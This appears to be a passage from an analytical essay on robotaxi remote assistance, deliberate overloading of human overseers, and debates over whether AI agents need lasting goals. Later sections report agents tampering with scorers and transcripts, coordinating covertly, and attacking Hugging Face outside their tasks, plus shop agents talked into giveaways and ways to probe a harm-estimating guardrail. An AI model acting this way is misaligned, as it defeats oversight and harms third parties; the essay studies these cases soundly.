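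Sending people to rescue a robotaxi suits exploits that cause harm slowly and leave the car stationary. Even then, finding the car can take up most of the rescue time. Jacobs reports in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that a tow operator in Los Angeles said her crews spend ten minutes to an hour just looking for the vehicle.

### When many cars call at once

Suppose ten agents support 200 cars, and each car needs two minutes of help an hour. The cars then need 400 minutes of help an hour and the agents can provide 600, so the agents are busy two-thirds of the time. If the cars need help independently of one another, about seven need it at any moment, and most get it immediately.

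If 60 cars call at once, the agents answer ten every two minutes, so the last ten wait ten minutes and the average wait is five. Cars that call later are delayed too. The 60 calls require 120 minutes of agent time, and if ordinary requests keep arriving, only about 3.3 minutes of agent time are free each minute, so clearing the backlog would take about 36 minutes.

A lasting increase is worse. If every car needed four minutes of help an hour, the agents would receive 800 minutes of work an hour but could do only 600. The wait would grow by about 20 minutes every hour until the company added staff or took cars off the road.

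Cars that run the same software respond to the same situation in the same way, so one event can make many of them send the same question to remote staff at once. Sixty cars that acted independently would almost never contact them at the same moment.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, darkening many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company adopted these checks out of caution when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog.

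According to a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026), signals began failing around noon but caused little trouble at first. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

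People had to retrieve the cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the local transportation authority. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered. Agents who handle each car separately may not notice this.

The overload also affected Waymo's phone line for emergency services. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called it 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called a hearing on the blackout, contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds that state law requires.

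Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That distinction is fair, because each car did what its designers intended. But their rule works only while remote staff answer quickly, so the number of staff was part of the safety design.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, though remote staff will check fewer crossings. They may not help with other events that affect many cars at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the streets. San Francisco's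 mayor has since complained to the state that Waymo's cars made traffic worse on July 4, 2026.

### How well people watch machines

Research on human monitors gives reasons to limit what companies ask of them. In a study the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported in 1948, people watched a moving pointer for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. An employee who watched robotaxis all day for a rare exploit would have a similar task.

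Waymo avoids this problem by having agents respond to requests, but the agents see only what the car's software sends them. The software can detect that the car is stuck more easily than it can detect why. An agent who sees the camera image would probably recognize a prank with a cone immediately. A series of pranks is harder to notice, because each request goes to whichever agent is free and usually takes seconds. The seven Denver incidents could have gone to seven agents, each of whom saw one blocked car. Someone has to compare the records afterward to find that one man is responsible.

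People also trust automation too much. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that people are most likely to check a machine's work poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. An agent with a long queue of nearly identical requests, almost all of them safe to approve, is in a similar position. Waymo measures its agents partly by how quickly they handle a request, which may add to the pressure, but it also requires retraining after mistakes and encourages tired agents to take breaks.

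Machines can also rely too much on people. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but it did not in this case. Human oversight can therefore introduce errors as well as correct them, and the report on this case doesn't show which happens more often.

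### Attacking the overseers' workload

The San Francisco overload was an accident, but an opponent could try to cause one. In the example with ten agents, ordinary requests leave 200 minutes of spare capacity an hour. An opponent who triggered 100 extra two-minute requests an hour would use all of it, and any further request would make the queue grow. Twenty people could do this if each stopped a car every twelve minutes. A similar calculation for Waymo would require figures the company keeps private.

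A single worldwide pool of remote agents is harder to overload than a pool for one city, because the opponent has to occupy far more people. If the attack succeeds, though, cars in other cities have to wait too. Field crews are easier to overload, since a technician can reach only one disabled car at a time.

Operators can answer urgent requests first, call in extra staff, and group requests that come from the same street. They can also suspend the service, as Waymo did during the blackout. But if the opponent wants the cars off the road, as Safe Street Rebel did, suspending the service achieves that. Automatic shutdowns had the same drawback for the web servers that Shacham and colleagues studied.

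The most effective protection may be to reduce how often cars need to ask a person for help. A car that could safely back away from a cone in the road might need no help, though a cone on its hood would still need somebody to remove it, even if the car recognized the prank. Developers also have to test whether such changes make the cars too careless. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because of problems at closed freeway lanes and at intersections where people were directing traffic. California had already banned them from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

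## Whether adaptive opponents call for an AI agent with lasting goals

A Waymo car that a prankster traps with cones doesn't learn from the experience, but the company can compare records from all its cars and change their software. The prankster faces a fixed policy until the company makes that change. Some writers on AI think developers who update their systems this way can keep up with almost any opponent. Others expect them to lose to systems that act and learn for themselves, and think competition will push developers to build agents with goals of their own.

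### Adaptation by a development process

Drexler is the main defender of the first view. He argues that military and economic competition create demand for particular services, such as disarming an opponent, and that neither in itself requires an agent with open-ended goals. Services can improve quickly because developers pool the experience of many copies. A fleet of $N$ cars gathers a given amount of driving experience in $1/N$ of the time one car would need. If developers correct each new error promptly, any particular car has at most about a $1/N$ chance of making it, or one in 3,000 for a fleet of Waymo's size.

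That bound assumes the error does its damage about once before the correction arrives. An opponent who has found the error can use it until then. If opponents use it $r$ times a day, they succeed about

$$r\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{repair}})$$

times. Twenty people who each use a trick twice a day succeed 560 times if developers need three days to notice it and eleven to test and release a fix. The cone pranks in Denver did little damage, so a fix within a few weeks would be fast enough there. It would be far too slow for a trading program that loses money many times a second. The fix also has to remove the error, which Meta's update of Muse-Spark mostly failed to do.

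Drexler expects developers to find many errors before opponents do by having independent AI systems attack and criticize each design. For defense against very advanced AI, he proposes simulated contests between attackers (a red team) and defenders (a blue team). The simulations would be biased in the attackers' favor, but the defenders would have far more resources. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red is a small version of this idea. In both cases, the defenders prepare only for attacks the red team finds.

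Drexler also accepts that some decisions, such as those in missile defense and high-frequency trading, must be made too fast for people and need direct AI control. He would leave strategy to people, since its quality matters more than its speed. They can approve a plan in advance that includes very fast responses, as US nuclear strategy does, and in an emergency they can choose quickly from a list of good options. He thinks surprises that require a large change of strategy at superhuman speed are likely to be rare.

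This last estimate is the weakest part of his argument, because an adaptive opponent influences which surprises occur. An enemy who knows that the other side needs an hour to approve a new strategy has a reason to prepare something that unfolds in minutes. Good preparation would leave fewer such openings, but nobody can know how many remain.

### The case for agents

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argues that AI systems which only give advice will lose to systems that act. One reason is speed. Suppose people account for a share $h$ of the time a decision takes, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

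$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If people account for half the time a process takes, improving the machine can never make the process more than twice as fast. Removing the people speeds it up more as the machine improves, so a firm may remove them even if the machine is worse than they are in other respects.

People can also become the weak point. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with a program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 wins increasingly came from the human opponent's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

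Gwern's second argument is that acting improves learning. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records contain few examples of what happens after one. A system trained on those records may behave strangely outside routine use, and he expects competition to expose this quickly. A system that acts can seek out the cases it has learned least about. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and reached superhuman strength only after playing against itself.

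In the essay, Gwern makes a good case for letting AI systems act, but a much weaker one for giving them lasting goals. Most of his examples are actions within a bounded task, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine, which data to train on or which move to try in a practice game. Learning by acting also doesn't guarantee robustness. The simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues tested had learned that way, and it still played badly when its opponent lay down.

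The AI researcher Richard Ngo comes closer to arguing for lasting goals. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) describes a trade-off between safety and competitiveness. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and human designers may divide them worse than a system would learn to by itself. A separate service that coordinates all the others may need broad knowledge of the world and very long training episodes, which would make it resemble the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

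Ngo also expects pressure to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, a company has little reason to keep the executive, and its owners may tell the system to maximize shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous, and in his report he calls money-maximizing agents a particularly difficult problem. The two disagree mainly about how much a company would gain by building such an agent.

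The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (Alexander, 2019), raises the problem of tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defense against a nuclear attack. There is little experience to pool for such tasks, so people rely on common sense, which draws on knowledge of many unrelated subjects. Drexler answers that an AI system could have such broad knowledge, and even learn during the task, and still be a service. Alexander isn't sure that Drexler is right, and he expects eventual pressure to build agents if services turn out to be less effective than agents.

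Military competition makes that pressure stronger. A country that waits for a safer design may fall behind, and although a commander's aims are harder to write down than a trader's, there are usable substitutes, such as territory held. This could explain why a government would deploy an agent with a lasting goal, but it doesn't show that the agent would be harder to exploit.

### What a lasting goal might add

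An agent that cares about results beyond the current task could do better against an opponent, because it has a reason to remember opponents, probe them, plan far ahead and look for new ways to achieve those results. A system without a lasting goal can also do each of these things, though not as completely.

A shared database can give bounded systems a memory of earlier encounters. A program that compared incident reports by place, time and method would probably have linked the cone pranks in Denver after two or three. Libratus, the poker program, did something similar when it used each day's bets to choose what to repair overnight. Such memory includes only what the designers chose to record, and the repair may come too late. An agent with lasting goals would face the same difficulty if its opponents kept changing their identities.

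Choosing what to try can be far more efficient than waiting for information. Suppose a seller has a fixed secret reserve price between 0 and 1 dollar. A bidder who always tries the middle of the remaining range can locate the reserve to within a tenth of a cent in ten bids, while one who bids at random needs roughly 2,000. Gwern cites a similar result from machine learning. The bidder's method is bounded because it stops after the tenth bid. The method fails if the seller notices the pattern and moves the reserve, so the bidder needs some model of how the seller reacts.

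Unlike Hedge, a program that plans can accept a loss now to influence an opponent later. Its developer can allow for this by making the task longer, without giving the program an open-ended goal. In the earlier auction example, where each reserve equals the program's last bid, dropping the bid from 0.8 to 0.3 loses one round but earns 0.7 over two rounds instead of 0.4. Looking one round ahead is enough to find the better plan. An opponent with a longer memory requires a longer horizon, but the developer can still end the task after a season of auctions. The limit that Arora and colleagues proved for policy regret still applies.

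Bounded substitutes are weakest when they need a means of responding that their developers didn't anticipate. A trapped robotaxi can do only what its software allows. Its developers might add a loud warning or an automatic call to the police, but they have to think of each option first. During the incident, a general language model could suggest an option they had missed, and ordinary code or a person could decide whether to permit it. Wider permissions let the system respond faster to an unforeseen trick, but they also let an opponent gain more by misleading it.

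Finding a new response under pressure therefore takes general ability and permission to act, and a lasting goal provides neither. Such a goal could give an agent initiative between tasks. For example, an agent that cared about the fleet's performance might investigate the Denver incidents without being asked. But a company can also assign that job as a standing service, with a limited budget and a requirement to report to staff. Whether the service still counts as bounded depends on how much it may do on its own, and Drexler concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

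### Using a goal as bait

A lasting goal also gives an opponent something to exploit. Suppose an AI shopkeeper has the goal of maximizing profit over the coming year. A customer asks for \$30 off and promises monthly orders that would bring in \$240 of profit. If the shopkeeper estimates a 20 percent chance that the promise is true, the expected gain is \$48, which is more than the discount, so it agrees. The customer never comes back. A till with fixed prices would have charged the full amount, because it doesn't take future orders into account. The shopkeeper could learn to give promises less weight, but a patient customer could then place a few honest orders before asking for a larger favor.

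Concern for the future can also help a shopkeeper refuse discounts, since giving in to one customer encourages others to ask. But a rule against unapproved discounts has the same effect, and customers can't change it by arguing.

In early 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a shopkeeper in Project Vend, an experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices and kept notes from one conversation to the next. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them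 again within days.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase with newer models, better tools and another agent as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as making the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent was supposed to protect profits, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

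That same month, The Wall Street Journal reported on a version of the shop in its own newsroom. Journalists persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, including a game console, and used forged board documents to get past its chief executive. The shop ended up more than \$1,000 in debt. The vending-machine agent that OpenAI's GPT-Red attacked in 2026 also cut its prices when an attacker told it to.

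These shopkeepers were instructed to pursue profit, but their training had also made them eager to please customers, and this often took priority. The results are therefore good evidence that telling a language model to pursue profit doesn't make it robust. They are weaker evidence about an agent trained to pursue profit above all else. Such an agent would probably give fewer discounts, but it could still fall for false promises of profit, and its owners would have more reason to worry about how it treated customers.

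### Agents that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

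In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a known software flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages, where they could leave one another messages by creating directories. About 1,200 agents did this, and within days they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

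Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting the flaw. They wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to replace the target software, alter their transcripts or tamper with the scoring. One agent, which joined about ten hours after the board began, sent out hundreds of assignments. Others put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gain information for the group. About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks.

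The agents had, in effect, all the abilities a lasting goal is supposed to provide. The board preserved what earlier agents had learned, and the group probed the scorer, divided up long projects and found methods nobody had intended. METR found that they reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. This is strong evidence that persistence and coordination help against an obstacle nobody has explained to the agents.

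But each of these agents had only a bounded assignment, to pass the test, and the shared effort grew out of many agents trying to pass. Drexler argues that strong optimization for a bounded task leaves a system no spare effort for anything else. Here the attack was a way to pass the test, so pressure to succeed could encourage it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of advanced AI, warns that AIs trained to be more effective tend to become more driven and agent-like. Developers therefore have to limit how an agent may do its task as well as the task itself.

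Persistence was only one cause. OpenAI calls one of the models involved a "highly-persistent internal model", but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the impossible tasks and the shared package store both contributed. If the store had kept users apart, the agents would have lost their main channel. A limit on effort would have made them give up on impossible tasks, but also on some hard tasks they could have solved.

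### The cost in testing

A developer can test a frozen refund agent one conversation at a time and replay a failure from a complete log. Both become much harder when agents can influence one another. A group of 1,200 agents has about 719,000 pairs, and what any agent does may depend on messages left hours earlier by agents that have since stopped.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about \$400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the communication was missing from their data. The agents had also tampered with part of the evidence. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained commands disguised as something else, though only on a small scale.

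This covered mainly one week of activity and excluded the earlier incidents in training. A fuller investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the planned remedies addressed the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Meanwhile, an opponent could keep exploiting any weakness in the agents, so the slower investigation loses some of the speed that made persistent agents attractive.

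### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to make AI more capable without giving it goals. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would form theories to account for what the system observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so that the system didn't act as if its leading theory were certain.

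Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, given what it knows:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \text{context})$$

The guardrail blocks the action if the probability is above a chosen threshold. It doesn't need a plan of its own and can run the same check on every request. This could stop an agent from carrying out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, as long as the agent can't bypass the check.

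The guardrail would still be a fixed target. If it occasionally approves a harmful proposal, an agent can keep submitting variations until one gets through. This is easier if the agent can see the estimated probability of harm and revise its proposals to lower it. Caution about uncertain cases would make the search harder, but an opponent could then submit confusing but harmless requests until the guardrail blocked useful work. The operator would need to hide the scores, limit repeated proposals and have people review the rejected ones.
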